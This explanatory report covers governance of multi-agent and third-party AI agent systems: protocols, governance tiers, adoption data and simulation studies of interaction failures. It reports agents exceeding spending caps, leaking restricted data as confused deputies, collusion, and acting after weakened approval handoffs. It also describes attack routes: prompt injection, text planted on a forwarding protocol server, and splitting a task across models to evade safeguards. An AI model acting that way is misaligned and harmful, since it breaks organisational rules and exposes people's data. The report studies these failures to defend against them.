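# Governing multi-agent systems and third-party AI agents

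## What are multi-agent systems and third-party agents?

An AI agent is a system in which a language model plans a task, acts through tools, observes the result and repeats until the task is done. A multi-agent system consists of two or more such agents, at least one of which can affect another's actions or the information it has. A third-party agent is one that the organisation using it (the deployer) did not build and whose workings it can only partly see. Some third-party agents come from a vendor, an outside company that supplies an agent or the model, platform or tool on which an agent runs. Others, called counterparty agents, act for someone other than the deployer, such as a shopper's agent that contacts a retailer's help desk.

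Governing such systems means deciding what each agent may do, who monitors it and who is accountable for the outcome. Approving systems one at a time works poorly because agents that are safe on their own can fail together, and a vendor can change its agent after the buyer has approved it.

### The parts of an agent

An agent differs from a chatbot in that it responds to the outcomes of its own actions as well as to prompts, according to Gradient Institute's *New report examines risks and controls for AI agents*. If a user asks for a meeting room, a chatbot explains how to book one and then waits for the next prompt. An agent checks the calendar, finds the room taken, tries another, books it and confirms that the booking was recorded.

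The research organisation Gradient Institute wrote the report behind that announcement, *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), which is the Australian AI Safety Institute's first publication. The report divides an agent into a model, a harness and a scaffold. The model does the planning. The harness is software that runs a cycle of turning the model's output into actions and feeding the results back as new input. It can also hold an action until a person approves it. The scaffold is further software that gives the model its tools, memory and connections to other services. A fixed workflow that calls a language model at certain steps has no such cycle, so Reid and colleagues do not count it as an agent. They use "plan" for output that would count as planning if a person produced it, without implying anything about how the model produces it.

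Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority gives a more detailed list in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), which adds the written instructions that define the agent's role, the protocols through which it communicates, the controls that limit it and the logs that record what it did. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with its counterparts in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, treats an agent's privileges as one of its key attributes, alongside its goals and its model. Including these permissions seems right for governance purposes, because a model that can make payments poses different risks from the same model when it can only read one database.

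IMDA distinguishes an agent's action-space from its autonomy. The action-space is the range of things the agent can do, which depends on its tools and its permissions for those tools. Autonomy is the degree to which the agent can choose how to proceed, which depends on its instructions and on how closely people are involved. Human involvement ranges from approving every action to auditing the record afterwards. A refund agent that follows a detailed procedure may have a consequential action-space but little autonomy, while a research agent that can only read may have the reverse. Computer-use agents, a newer type, have a much larger action-space because they operate a screen and browser directly. They can do nearly anything a person could do at the same machine, without a purpose-built tool for each action.

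### Three arrangements and two protocols

Several agents form one system when they are linked. The link may be a message in plain language, a structured call from one program to another, or a shared file that they can edit. Two agents that never exchange a message can therefore form a multi-agent system if they work on the same calendar or codebase. Reid and colleagues note that each running instance of a single design has its own context and behaves as a distinct agent. The number of agents can also change, since some agents create sub-agents to handle parts of a task.

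IMDA describes three simple arrangements, though many real systems mix them.

- **A sequence.** Each agent's output becomes the next agent's input. In an insurer's claims process, a triage agent might pass the claim number, policy number, incident date and amount to an assessment agent.
- **A supervisor with specialists.** One agent divides the work and calls others to do the pieces. Commercial coding agents already do this when they start several worker agents on sub-tasks in parallel.
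- **Peers that hand work to one another**, which IMDA calls a swarm. Reid and colleagues give an example of such a handoff: a general staff assistant passes a travel request to a booking agent, and the booking agent sends it back when the departure airport is missing.

A well-defined task with known steps suits a sequence of agents, and an open-ended task that needs several lines of inquiry may suit a swarm. Dividing work among specialist agents can also improve control, because each agent can have only the tools and permissions its job requires, whereas a single agent doing everything needs all of them. But splitting the work adds handoffs, which create more chances for misunderstanding.

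Much of this traffic uses two open standards. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024, gives an agent a common way to reach tools and outside systems (Granados, 2026, *MCP 2026 changes the rules*). The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), which Google launched in April 2025 and later gave to the Linux Foundation, lets one agent read a description of what another can do and delegate a task to it.

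A2A spread to more than 150 organizations and to major cloud platforms in its first year, according to the Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms*. The first stable version, in March 2026, added cryptographic signatures to agents' descriptions of themselves. A signature can establish who issued a description, but not how the agent behaves. The Agentic AI Foundation illustrates the limit with a planning agent that delegates a route to a vendor's agent it has never dealt with before. The protocol covers the request and the reply, but not whatever the vendor's agent calls inside its own process. A deployer that connects to a vendor this way gets a record of the messages exchanged but cannot see what the vendor's agent did between them.

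### How an outside agent arrives

Purchasing departments buy only some third-party agents. The simplest case is an agent bought as a service, such as a customer-service agent that a specialist vendor supplies ready-made, often with the vendor's own engineers to fit it to the buyer's systems. A similar case is an agent that a deployer builds for itself on a vendor's platform, such as Microsoft Copilot Studio or Amazon Bedrock Agents. The deployer writes the instructions and grants the permissions, but the vendor runs the platform.

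Vendors can also add agents to software that the organisation already owns. Reid and colleagues emphasise the large office suites, because vendors that embed agents in everyday productivity tools make them available to non-technical staff by default. Microsoft's Scout, for example, connects to the other Microsoft applications and draws on chat, email and calendar. Such a feature requires no new contract, so a review triggered only by new contracts will miss it.

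A third party may also supply a tool or component that somebody adds to an existing agent. The Australian Signals Directorate describes a hypothetical support system whose owner adds a third-party scheduling component without thoroughly reviewing its privileges, and grants it broad access at start-up. Such a component may be ordinary software or another agent, since one agent can call another the same way it calls a tool. An entry labelled "tool" in a configuration file may not show which it is.

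Counterparty agents can arrive without the deployer deciding to acquire them. A customer may send an AI browser, or a personal agent built on OpenClaw (an open-source framework released in January 2026), to a company's support page. Sometimes the deployer can tell that it is dealing with an agent. Mastercard's Agent Pay, which launched in Australia in January 2026, lets some Commonwealth Bank and Westpac cardholders authorise an agent to buy things for them, and the merchant, the merchant's bank and the cardholder's bank can each recognise that an agent made the purchase. An ordinary web form or phone line may provide no such signal.

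These routes are harder to tell apart in code than on paper. In an April post, Microsoft (2026) tells developers that they can replace a local agent with a remote one over A2A without changing the program that calls it, and that a few lines of code will open an internal agent to external partners. An engineer can thus turn an in-house system into one that spans two companies in an afternoon, through a code change that doesn't look like procurement.

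### Three tiers of governance

Reid and colleagues sort deployments into three tiers by the least governance that any two interacting agents have in common.

| Tier | Who sets the rules | What trust rests on | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Singular governance | One organisation, for every agent | The organisation knows where each agent came from | An orchestrator that coordinates specialist agents across one company's departments |
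| Federated governance | Several organisations under agreed rules, or a platform that sets terms for all of them | The agreement and the shared infrastructure | Retailers' pricing agents that compete on one online marketplace |
| Open environments | Nobody, for the whole | Verification case by case, or nothing | A personal agent that deals with airlines' and shops' websites on the open web |

Because the test is the minimum, one outside agent is enough to move a system to another tier. The move mainly changes how much the deployer can control. In the singular tier, the deployer can apply every control itself. In the federated tier, it governs its own agents and relies for the rest on a contract with others and on shared technical systems that enforce it, such as common message formats and identity checks. In an open environment, it can restrict what its own agents do and whom they deal with,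 but rules for the whole population would need collective action.

Reid and colleagues use "organisation" to mean any unit with governing authority, including a division or a team. Two departments of one bank that run their agents under separate rules may therefore already be in the federated tier. Large companies will probably find this uncomfortable, because common ownership alone does not place a system in the easiest tier.

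When a vendor runs an agent or its underlying model for a single deployer, Reid and colleagues regard the two as jointly deploying one agent, which remains in the deployer's singular tier. The deployer must have authority over the system but need not operate every control itself. A supplier's or customer's own agent falls outside this tier because someone else governs it independently. If two companies rent identical agents from the same vendor and the agents negotiate with each other, each company governs its own copy and deals with the other's as a counterparty. The pair's tier then depends on whether the companies have accepted common rules. Customers who have logged in and can be relied on to follow the terms of use belong to the federated tier, and anonymous visitors belong to the open tier.

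This is a sensible way to assign responsibility, since it stops a deployer from disowning an agent merely because a vendor hosts it. But the same tier covers both agents the deployer built, which it can inspect and change, and vendors' agents, which it can inspect and change only as far as the product and the contract allow. For vendors' agents, "singular governance" therefore describes the deployer's formal position better than its practical control.

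There is also some tension in how Reid and colleagues describe a system's move from one tier to the next. They write that an organisation enters a tier through its own deployment decisions, but they also warn that a system built for human customers or suppliers can be in the wrong tier without anyone noticing, because a customer or supplier has started using an agent. These statements are consistent only if opening a public service desk already counts as the decision to enter the tier, and it is safer for a deployer to assume that it does.

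### What organisations were running in 2026

To describe practice in mid-2026, Reid and colleagues consulted people at online marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and start-ups that sell agents. They found two dominant patterns. Agents helped staff inside organisations with coding, research and scheduling, where a person or a program can check the output. Companies also used tightly limited agents for high-volume, outward-facing work such as extracting data from documents or answering routine queries. When these outward-facing systems had several stages, one agent typically passed the full context to the next and then stopped, so often only one was active at a time.

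The authors described deliberate coordination among agents as "rare". Organisations had several agents but were not connecting them into systems, and the authors had not yet seen a company link agents across business functions through explicit protocols. The two exceptions they named were coding agents that start their own worker agents, and different employees' productivity agents that happen to work in the same document, calendar or codebase.

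In an earlier study, *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), Pan and colleagues surveyed 306 practitioners and carried out 20 case studies. They also found that deployed agents tended to combine fewer models than experimental ones and to run for fewer steps before a person intervened. They interpret this as a deliberate choice to make agents more reliable. *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities* (2026) reports that 68% of the production agents in that survey ran for at most ten steps before they needed a human. Models have improved a good deal since then, so the figure is better evidence of how cautious deployers were in 2025 than of what agents can do now.

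Surveys of large companies show more coordination among agents than the consultations did. Between late April and late May 2026, KPMG, the audit and advisory firm, surveyed 204 leaders of US organisations with revenue of at least $1 billion. Its *AI Investment and Agent Deployment Hold Steady Amid Growing Focus on Pragmatism* (2026) reports that 18% were orchestrating several agents across workflows, up from 9% a quarter earlier, while the share deploying any agents barely changed (53%, against 55%). The 18% represents only about 37 companies, so the exact rate of growth deserves little weight. Orchestration across workflows was less common in KPMG's global survey from early 2026, at 9% of organisations, with 17% developing or implementing multi-agent systems, according to TechInformed.

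Individual cases have also appeared. In July, PYMNTS's *Super Agents Are Connecting What Enterprise Software Kept Separate* (2026) described how the clothing company Levi Strauss had built specialist agents for human resources, finance, IT and retail operations and was connecting them through one interface. This is close to what Reid and colleagues had not yet seen, although a common interface for staff does not necessarily mean that the agents exchange work. By October, Microsoft's *Global enterprise multi-agent systems in production* was setting out design practices drawn from customers' systems, in which an orchestrator delegates to specialist agents across several regions. Microsoft's account is good evidence that such systems exist, but because the company sells hosting for them, it is weak evidence of how common they are.

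"Rare" therefore looks too strong for the largest companies, where about one in five reported coordinated agents by the spring of 2026, but still roughly right for organisations in general. Part of the gap comes from definitions, since orchestrating agents across workflows is a looser criterion than connecting business functions through explicit protocols. Size also matters. *The state of AI in 2026*, McKinsey's annual survey (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026), found that 40% of respondents from organisations with revenue above $1 billion were scaling agents, up from 27% a year before, while smaller organisations stayed at 22%. That question covered agents of any kind, connected or not. Figures on deliberate orchestration also leave out links that nobody designed, and a company with agents in its office suite, code editor and customer-service software may have many of those.

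## Why can agents that are safe one by one fail together?

An approval process usually tests an agent against its own limits, such as how much it may spend, which records it may read and how often it must get a task right. Many of an organisation's rules instead apply to a total or an outcome, such as a department's budget or the requirement that customer data stay inside the company. Even if every agent stays within its own limits, the group may break one of these rules. Ruling that out requires checking that no combination of permitted actions can break the rule, which a reviewer who sees one agent at a time cannot do.

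An interaction failure occurs when dealings between agents contribute to a breach of an organisation's rule or aim. It can happen even if no agent malfunctions.

### Three worked examples

Suppose a company runs four purchasing agents, each with a monthly limit of 5,000, on a shared budget of 12,000. If each agent spends its full 5,000, all four stay within their limits, but the company spends 20,000. Lowering each limit to 3,000 would keep the total within budget, but it would also block a purchase of 4,000 even in a month when the other agents buy nothing. A shared ledger works better if it checks the balance and reserves the money in a single step. Otherwise two agents can each read a balance of 4,000, each spend 3,000, and overdraw the budget by 2,000.

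If a process has six steps, and each independently succeeds 95% of the time, all six succeed in about 74% of runs (0.95⁶). The process therefore fails about one run in four, even though every agent in it passed a 95% test. For the whole process to succeed 95% of the time, each step would have to succeed about 99.1% of the time. Checking each step also helps. If the check catches 80% of failures and triggers one retry, which again succeeds 95% of the time, the whole process succeeds in about 93% of runs.

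This calculation also applies to one agent that performs six steps alone. Using several agents adds handoffs and often divides the work among several owners, who each measure only their own step rather than the whole process.

In the last example, three agents review the same document, and each misses 10% of errors. If their misses are independent, all three miss the same error 0.1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). But suppose half of each agent's misses come from a shared cause, such as a blind spot in the model all three use. Then all three miss the same 5% of errors because of that cause alone, about fifty times the rate for independent reviewers. Adding more reviewers with the same blind spot can't bring the rate below 5%.

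This is a correlated failure, in which many agents make the same error at once because they share a model, a vendor or instructions. But correlation makes the six-step process fail less often, because when failures fall in the same runs, more of the other runs are left intact. In either case, a deployer cannot work out how often the system will fail from each agent's failure rate alone.

### Permissions that combine

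The same gap exists for agents' capabilities. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) formally proves that two agents can reach a forbidden result together even when neither can reach it alone. The proof treats a system as a set of capabilities plus rules of the form "whoever has all of these capabilities also gains that one". The closure of a set of capabilities is everything obtainable by applying the rules until nothing new appears.

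Suppose a company forbids sending customer records outside the company. One of its agents can read customer records, and another can send email outside the company. Each agent passes its review because neither can break the rule alone, but together they can read the records and email them out.

The proof assumes that the agents pool what they have, which in practice requires a link between them. A deployer can therefore prevent the leak by filtering or cutting that link, or by removing a permission. Narrow permissions are one advantage of specialist agents, but they protect a company less than they appear to if the agents can pass anything to one another.

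Spera examined 900 records of tasks from public benchmarks and found that 42.6% included a step that needed several capabilities at once. Such dependencies appear to be common in ordinary work, but the figure doesn't measure how often they lead to something forbidden. Once someone has written down the rules, a computer can quickly check a given group of agents. Writing down the rules is probably the hard part for agents with general-purpose tools such as a browser. Spera has a commercial interest in the method, which is the subject of a provisional patent.

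Communication protocols have a similar weakness. *AgentRFC* (2026) describes a client that connects to one server, which quietly forwards requests to a second. Text that an attacker plants on the second server can reach the client through the first, and the client cannot verify the chain of servers it relies on. A security review of the protocol or a server alone could miss this.

### A taxonomy of failures between agents

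*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) provides the most widely used classification of these problems. It distinguishes three failure modes by what the agents' goals are and whether anyone wants them to cooperate.

**Miscoordination** occurs when agents share a goal but fail to act together. Hammond and colleagues trained one copy of GPT-3.5 on American driving rules, under which cars move right to let an emergency vehicle pass, and another on Indian rules, under which they move left. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for copies without this training. Each specialised model had learned its own country's rule, and the failures came from pairing them.

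**Conflict** occurs when agents with different goals end up with an outcome that could have been better for at least one of them and worse for none. In simulations that Hammond and colleagues cite, language models shared a fishing lake, a pasture or a limit on pollution. Even the most advanced models kept the resource from collapsing in only 54% of runs. An everyday example is an assistant that reserves a table at every restaurant in town so its user can decide later.

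**Collusion** is cooperation that nobody outside the group wants, as when competitors keep prices high. After German petrol stations began to adopt pricing algorithms in 2017, margins rose by 28% in markets with two competitors. Those algorithms were much simpler than language models. Their owners may not have intended the result, since an algorithm can learn that high prices are profitable.

Hammond and colleagues then list seven risk factors, conditions that make any of these failures more likely. The factors overlap, and one incident may involve several.

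| Risk factor | How it contributes to failure | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Information asymmetries | One agent has information that another needs but cannot verify | A buyer who cannot trust the seller's description turns down a good used car |
| Network effects | A small change in one agent or link alters the behaviour of the whole group | GPT-3.5 rewrote 100 news articles again and again, and correct answers to factual questions about them fell from about 96% to under 60% by the eighth rewrite |
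| Selection pressures | Training, customers or competition favour agents with harmful traits | Training that rewards an agent for beating others may make it more aggressive or deceptive |
| Destabilising dynamics | Agents react to one another in a loop that runs out of control | Two simple pricing bots on Amazon each ended up asking $24 million for a biology textbook |
| Commitment and trust | Agents cannot make believable promises, or make promises too rigid to undo | The Soviet "Dead Hand" system was to guarantee a nuclear launch if the country's leaders could no longer act |
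| Emergent agency | A group has an ability or goal that none of its members has | Separate tools for planning research, predicting the properties of molecules and making chemicals could together design a dangerous compound |
| Multi-agent security | An attacker exploits the combination of agents | A capable model with strict safeguards and a weaker model with few each produced vulnerable code in under 3% of attempts, but in 43% when an attacker split the work between them |

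The evidence behind these entries is uneven. The experiments used models from the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 period, so their failure rates are weak evidence about current agents. Hammond and colleagues knew of no risky case of emergent agency among advanced agents. When the Cooperative AI Foundation announced the taxonomy in *New Report* in February 2025, it acknowledged that most of these dynamics had not yet emerged. The taxonomy is best read as a list of things to look for.

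Better models will not prevent all of these failures. Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to decline as agents get better at communicating and predicting one another, but they warn that conflict and collusion may get worse, because a more capable agent is also better at pursuing a goal that clashes with someone else's. They also argue that aligning each agent with its principal (the person or organisation it acts for) is not enough, because two agents that serve their principals faithfully can still carry on a conflict between those principals, and do so faster than the principals would themselves.

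Bisconti, Galisai and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Single-Agent Safety*, organise much of the same material by scale:

- Micro-level risks arise between two to five agents. One is semantic drift, in which agents gradually come to use the same term differently.
- Meso-level risks arise among dozens or hundreds. An example is false consensus, in which similar models agree too early on a wrong answer.
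- Macro-level risks involve the whole system, and include miscoordination, escalating conflict and collusion.

Three properties of the system are supposed to predict how serious the risks become: who can influence whom, how hard the agents' reasoning and messages are to interpret, and how far their goals have drifted apart. Bisconti and colleagues propose a measure for each. To measure the first, one could time how long an error takes to reach half the agents.

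These measures are the more useful part of the taxonomy for a deployer, because Hammond and colleagues' categories explain why agents fail together but offer less to monitor day to day. The scale itself fits some risks poorly. It puts miscoordination at the level of the whole system, although two agents were enough to produce it in the driving experiment. It also counts sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with whoever it is dealing with, as an interaction risk, although testing a single model can reveal it. Bisconti and colleagues call their taxonomy conceptual and preliminary and have left the experiments to later work. They argue that a group of agents becomes unstable beyond a certain boundary, even if every agent is aligned, but nobody has yet measured that boundary.

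### Does existing governance miss the problem?

Bisconti and colleagues claim that most governance still constrains individual models but not their interactions. A good test of this claim is the Agentic AI Risk-Management Standards Profile, which the University of California, Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity published in February 2026. The profile extends the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide that many companies already use.

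According to the trade publication PPC Land (2026), the profile's guidance recognises that an agent which looks safe in isolation may still contribute to harm when it interacts with others. It acknowledges that most existing frameworks centre on the model and may be insufficient for agents that use tools and communicate with one another. It asks organisations to run adversarial tests on interactions between agents, and to compare a group's performance with that of individual agents working on parts of the same task. It also recommends limits on what agents can share and separate channels for agent traffic.

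Stanford Law School's *Kill Switches Don't Work If the Agent Writes the Policy*, a critique from March 2026, calls the profile the most comprehensive public framework of its kind but argues that its controls repeat the approach it warns against. The profile recommends that a person step in after a certain number of actions or amount of time without supervision, but by then the agent may already have made the important decisions. It recommends fixing permissions in advance, even though agents choose tools and delegate tasks as they work. Its shutdown procedure treats the agent as a single unit, but stopping an agent does not stop other agents it has already started and given access keys.

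The shutdown objection is the strongest, and the only one of the three that is specific to systems with several agents. The objection about human review is overstated, at least according to PPC Land, which describes mandatory review for high-risk actions and validation of an agent's plans before it carries them out. The critique also promotes a rival catalogue of 48 controls, many of which have the same limitation. One compares each proposed action with a list of approved actions, so four purchases of 5,000 would all pass. A person who approves purchases one by one would let them through too, unless the approval screen also shows what the other agents have spent. The catalogue does include a spending cap, but the cap protects the shared budget only if it covers all four agents together.

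By early 2026, the leading guidance addressed interactions between agents, but most controls still apply to only one agent or one action. The profile itself describes methods for measuring emergent behaviour as underdeveloped.

### What ordinary controls already solve

Much of this is not new. Spera acknowledges that security researchers have studied for decades how harmless permissions combine into harmful ones, and says the proof's contribution is to apply this to agents. Accountants long ago dealt with the problem of the four purchasers by using shared ledgers and purchase orders. Engineers routinely multiply the reliabilities of parts in a chain, and look for common causes of failure before they trust a backup.

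Reid and colleagues draw the same comparison with human organisations, which have always had to coordinate imperfect people. Organisations give each role only the access it needs. They separate duties, so the person who requests a payment cannot also approve it, and they keep records that let an auditor trace what happened. Reid and colleagues advise extending these practices to agents rather than inventing new ones.

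A deployer can also avoid much of the problem by using one agent or a fixed workflow instead of a multi-agent system, since either may be enough for the task. The survey *Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) describes a shift in this direction, in which developers specify the permitted sequence of steps and leave only local decisions to the model. The one-way handoffs that Reid and colleagues found in outward-facing systems also leave little room for misunderstanding.

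Single agents and fixed workflows have drawbacks too. If one agent holds every permission, a single successful prompt injection (text that an agent reads and then follows as an instruction) exposes all of them. Errors also still compound in a fixed workflow. If six steps each succeed independently 95% of the time, all six succeed only about 74% of the time, however a company arranges them. And a deployer that runs only one agent may still have to deal with agents from customers and suppliers, whose design it cannot choose. Still, a team that proposes several agents should have to explain why one would not be enough.

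### What is different about agents

Speed is one difference between agents and employees that weakens these familiar controls. A monthly budget report works for human buyers partly because they can spend only so much in a month, but software can exhaust a budget before anyone opens the report. On 6 May 2010, the US stock market lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes. Hammond and colleagues cite later research which found that high-frequency trading algorithms contributed to the crash but did not cause it.

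Putting a person in charge of a fast system may not help much. Two British crew members died in 2003 when a US air-defence battery, working automatically, fired a missile at their aircraft. The battery's operators had one minute to override it and chose to trust it. Financial markets use automatic circuit breakers, which halt trading when prices move too sharply. A similar stop on agents' spending or messages would act in time when a human reviewer might not.

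A company can also start hundreds of agents from one specification, and a flaw in that specification then appears in all of them. Reid and colleagues write that correlated failure on this scale has no analogue in a workforce of independently minded employees. That may be slightly too strong, since auditors who trained at the same firm also share blind spots, but employees differ from one another far more than copies of a model do. Shared flaws particularly weaken the separation of duties. If the agent that requests a payment and the agent that approves it run on the same model, a document that misleads one will probably mislead the other. Using a different vendor's model for approvals should help, but only partly, because developers train their models on overlapping data. For large payments, it seems safer to have a person do the second check, or ordinary software that compares the invoice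 with the order.

Deterrents that work on employees also fail with agents. An employee who splits a large order into small ones to get under a limit risks dismissal, and written policies depend on that risk more than companies often realize. An agent has no job to lose, and an instance may stop existing when its task ends. So software has to enforce rules that a company could once leave in a staff handbook, and people have to face the threat of consequences. Reid and colleagues therefore want an identifiable party to be accountable for each agent's actions, the business process it carries out and the limits placed on it.

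## What goes wrong among agents inside one organisation?

An organisation that governs all its own agents can read their logs, rewrite their instructions and cut the links between them. The agents' interactions still produce failures, and some of the best evidence comes from simulations, where researchers can trace each failure step by step. Ma, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *EAIR*, built five simulated company workflows, ran them with ten language models, traced the failures, repaired the workflows and ran them again. Nobody planted malicious instructions in what the agents read, although one workflow includes a customer who tries to get extra compensation.

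### Four criteria for an interaction failure

When a company's agents break a rule, it needs to know whether the dealings between them contributed, or it may repair the wrong thing. Ma and colleagues require four things before they call a case an interaction failure:

- **A boundary.** There is an identifiable point where the agents' work meets, such as a handoff, a review or a series of payments to one customer.
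- **A contribution.** What happened at that point introduced the violation, made it worse, authorised it, or let it through despite a check that belonged there.
- **A material effect.** The agents actually broke the organisation's rule, for example by giving restricted data to someone not entitled to it.
- **Evidence.** Specific steps in the log connect the boundary to the effect. If the log lacks those steps, the run counts as unassessed, not as safe.

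In one run, agents had already paid a customer $40, the most the company allowed per quarter. The billing agent looked up that total and paid another $10, and the service-recovery agent then read the new total of $50 and paid $15. Although both agents had read the total, this was an interaction failure because each payment was within the agent's own $20 limit and the excess came from payments by agents in different roles. A single agent that paid $30 without approval would simply have broken its own limit.

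The criteria also exclude near misses. If a specialist agent gives restricted data to an assistant, but the assistant does not pass it to the employee who asked, Ma and colleagues record this as an anomaly that a later step stopped. An agent also does not count as contributing if it repeats another agent's invented figure word for word, with every caveat intact.

### Five workflows and ten models

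Ma and colleagues analysed 1,158 runs, 1,020 of them from the five main experiments. Each workflow ran with ten models from seven vendors: OpenAI, DeepSeek, xAI, Moonshot, Alibaba, Mistral and Meta.

| Workflow | Rule to be kept | Runs that broke it | Range across models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Five service agents handle one customer's complaints | Compensation stays within $40 per customer per quarter | 47 of 60 (78.3%) | 33–100% |
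| An employee's assistant puts a question to an HR, finance or security specialist | The employee receives only data they may see | 70 of 90 (77.8%) | 11–100% |
| An orchestrator chooses an agent to review a contract | The review goes to the only agent that can read the company's policies | 149 of 240 (62.1%) | 17–92% |
| Six agents process a request for a discount | The email to the customer correctly states whether the discount has been approved or submitted for approval | 38 of 150 (25.3%) | 7–60% |
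| An agent reviews a colleague's explanation of an outage | The official report does not repeat a false claim that a vendor was to blame | 24 of 120 (20.0%) when a powerful executive made the claim | 0–67% |

No model was safest in every workflow. GPT-5.6 Terra had the lowest or joint-lowest failure rate in three workflows, but it let restricted data through in six of nine runs. Llama 3.3 70B, an older model, did so in only one of nine, but it misrouted 87.5% of contract reviews. A deployer therefore can't assume that a model that does well on one of these risks will do well on the others. The rates for individual models are rough, since each model had only six to 24 runs per workflow. In the compensation workflow, one more failed run would raise a model's failure rate from 33% to 50%.

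Ma and colleagues designed the workflows to expose weaknesses, so these rates do not estimate how often agents fail in real companies. The compensation cap appeared only in an employee handbook, and no software enforced it. Looking up earlier payments took six simulated minutes, while agents had targets of six to ten minutes per ticket. The study also did not test Anthropic's or Google's models. Still, rules that exist only in a handbook and staff who are short of time are common in real companies. Agents broke the cap in 26 of 30 runs under strong pressure to meet their targets, and still did so in 21 of 30 under mild pressure.

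### Handoffs that lose a condition

The discount workflow shows how a tentative remark can turn into a promise. In a meeting, a finance manager says they personally lean towards giving a customer 18% off. The pricing committee, which has the authority to decide, has not seen the request. One agent summarises the meeting, and later agents see only summaries and records.

Of the 146 first summaries that Ma and colleagues could assess, 137 dropped the manager's hedge. The facts about what the discount covered almost always survived. The next record, in the customer database, had four possible status values, none of which meant that one manager liked the idea but nobody had approved it. The decision's status most often went wrong at this step. When the database and the summary disagreed, the agent combining them chose the more definite version in 41 of 50 runs and never flagged the contradiction.

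Some distortion appeared in 96 runs, and in 60 of them a later agent stopped it before it reached the customer. The agent that decided whether to send the email made more than half of these catches. A company that removed this step to save time would lose most of its protection, and its records might not show why the step had mattered.

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, studied this mechanism on its own. A reviewing agent correctly identified that an action lacked a required approval. The model then wrote a handoff, and a separate agent that saw only the handoff and the task chose what to do. When the handoff kept the restriction unchanged, the last agent never took the forbidden action. When the handoff deferred responsibility for the problem, the last agent took the action in 60.8% of runs. Such a handoff may still mention the missing approval, but as a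 formality that somebody can complete later.

The remedy is a structured handoff, which has fixed fields instead of free text alone. Sun and colleagues used four: whether to stop, what is missing, who can supply it, and what the agent may do in the meantime. When they restored all four fields in 64 damaged handoffs and ran each through two models, the rate of forbidden actions fell from 85.2% to zero. In a separate comparison, the instruction to stop alone cut the rate from 81.2% to zero, whereas naming only the missing approval left it at 73.4%. A handoff should therefore specify what the next agent must not do, as well as what is missing.

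Two features of this experiment probably make structured handoffs look more effective than they would be in practice. The agents were told not to let caveats alone stop them, so the wording of the handoff mattered more than it would to an agent that was free to be cautious. Sun and colleagues also filled in the fields with correct information. In the discount workflow, agents had to fill in the record themselves, and adding four fields did not help. The email misstated the discount's status in 12 of 30 runs with the extra fields and in 9 of 30 without them. Ma and colleagues suspect that agents took completed approval fields as a sign that somebody had given approval. It seems safer for software to copy the status from the approver's own record than for an agent to type it in.

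Better instructions are an easier alternative to new structure. Cemri and colleagues' 2025 taxonomy sorts failures from seven multi-agent frameworks into fourteen kinds. Drawing on it, Meiklejohn (2026), in *Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 4*, argues that clearer role descriptions help with failures of specification, but not with failures between agents, where one agent misjudges what another needs to know. Sun and colleagues' results only partly support this. Prompting the last agent to check for authorisation cut forbidden actions to 1.6%, even though the damaged handoffs were not repaired. But any other agent that reads one of those handoffs without the prompt may still go wrong, so a deployer that relies on prompts has to prompt every agent that might read one.

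### Early mistakes carried forward

When agents work in sequence, every later agent works from material that may contain an earlier agent's mistake. *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines* (Barrak, 2025) measured the effect with 673 multiple-choice questions on programming, logic and school exams. A planner proposed an answer, an executor solved the problem after seeing the proposal, and a critic reviewed the result. Planners' error rates ranged from under 1% to about 40%, depending on the model and the type of question. No model in any later role repaired more than about 10% of the mistakes that reached it.

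Barrak also compared simple handoffs with structured ones, in which software checked each agent's output and passed it on in a consistent format. A sequence of three Claude Sonnet 4 agents answered 61.4% of the programming questions correctly with simple handoffs and 97.6% with structured ones. On the logic questions, the gains were between zero and about four percentage points. The structured sequences cost two to three times as much as single models and could take eight to ten times as long.

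Gemini 2.5 Pro, the strongest model, gained little from any of this. It answered 92.4% of the exam questions correctly on its own, and three copies with structured handoffs answered 93.5%. Structured handoffs mainly helped sequences that were doing badly. These results come from older models and multiple-choice questions, so the effects may differ in size for current agents doing open-ended work.

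Mistakes can also seem more reliable as agents pass them on. Ma and colleagues had an auditing agent inspect 100 logs from seven existing multi-agent frameworks, and it repeatedly found that one agent had restated another's uncertain claim as fact. In one coding task, an agent reported that a library still needed installing and included the output it expected from a test. The planner mistook the expected output for a real result and declared the fix verified. In a research task, the user wanted a count of edits up to June 2023. The search agent returned a total that included edits from as late as 2025, and the orchestrator gave it as the final answer.

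The remedy is to check work against the original task and the underlying evidence, because the previous agent's account may already contain the error. Running the coding test would have exposed the first mistake, and rereading the user's request the second. Since later agents fix so few errors, a deployer should add this check right after the plan as well as at the end.

### The confused deputy

When someone gets a program to use its permissions to do something they aren't allowed to do themselves, the program is called a confused deputy, a term from a 1988 article by Norm Hardy. Agents are prone to this because a specialist agent often needs access to more than the person asking is allowed to see, and because it tends to receive requests from another agent rather than directly from that person.

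Agents can leak confidential information even when nobody intends any harm. In one of Ma and colleagues' runs, an employee asks about a project's third-quarter budget. The employee's assistant can read only a public directory, so it sends the question to a finance specialist. The specialist retrieves the full record and replies to what looks like a trusted colleague. Its answer includes a sealed vendor bid of $2,437,910, which the assistant passes on to the employee.

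Specialists disclosed restricted data in 73 of the 90 runs, and assistants passed it on in 70. Every specialist had a channel through which it could ask who the original requester was and what they were allowed to see, but none did. HR specialists never revealed a colleague's pay in 30 runs, but they revealed performance ratings in 21. Evidently, a model's judgment of what is private can't replace a list of permissions.

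A filter that looks for exact matches to confidential text would have caught only 32 of the 70 leaks, because the agents often paraphrased what they disclosed.

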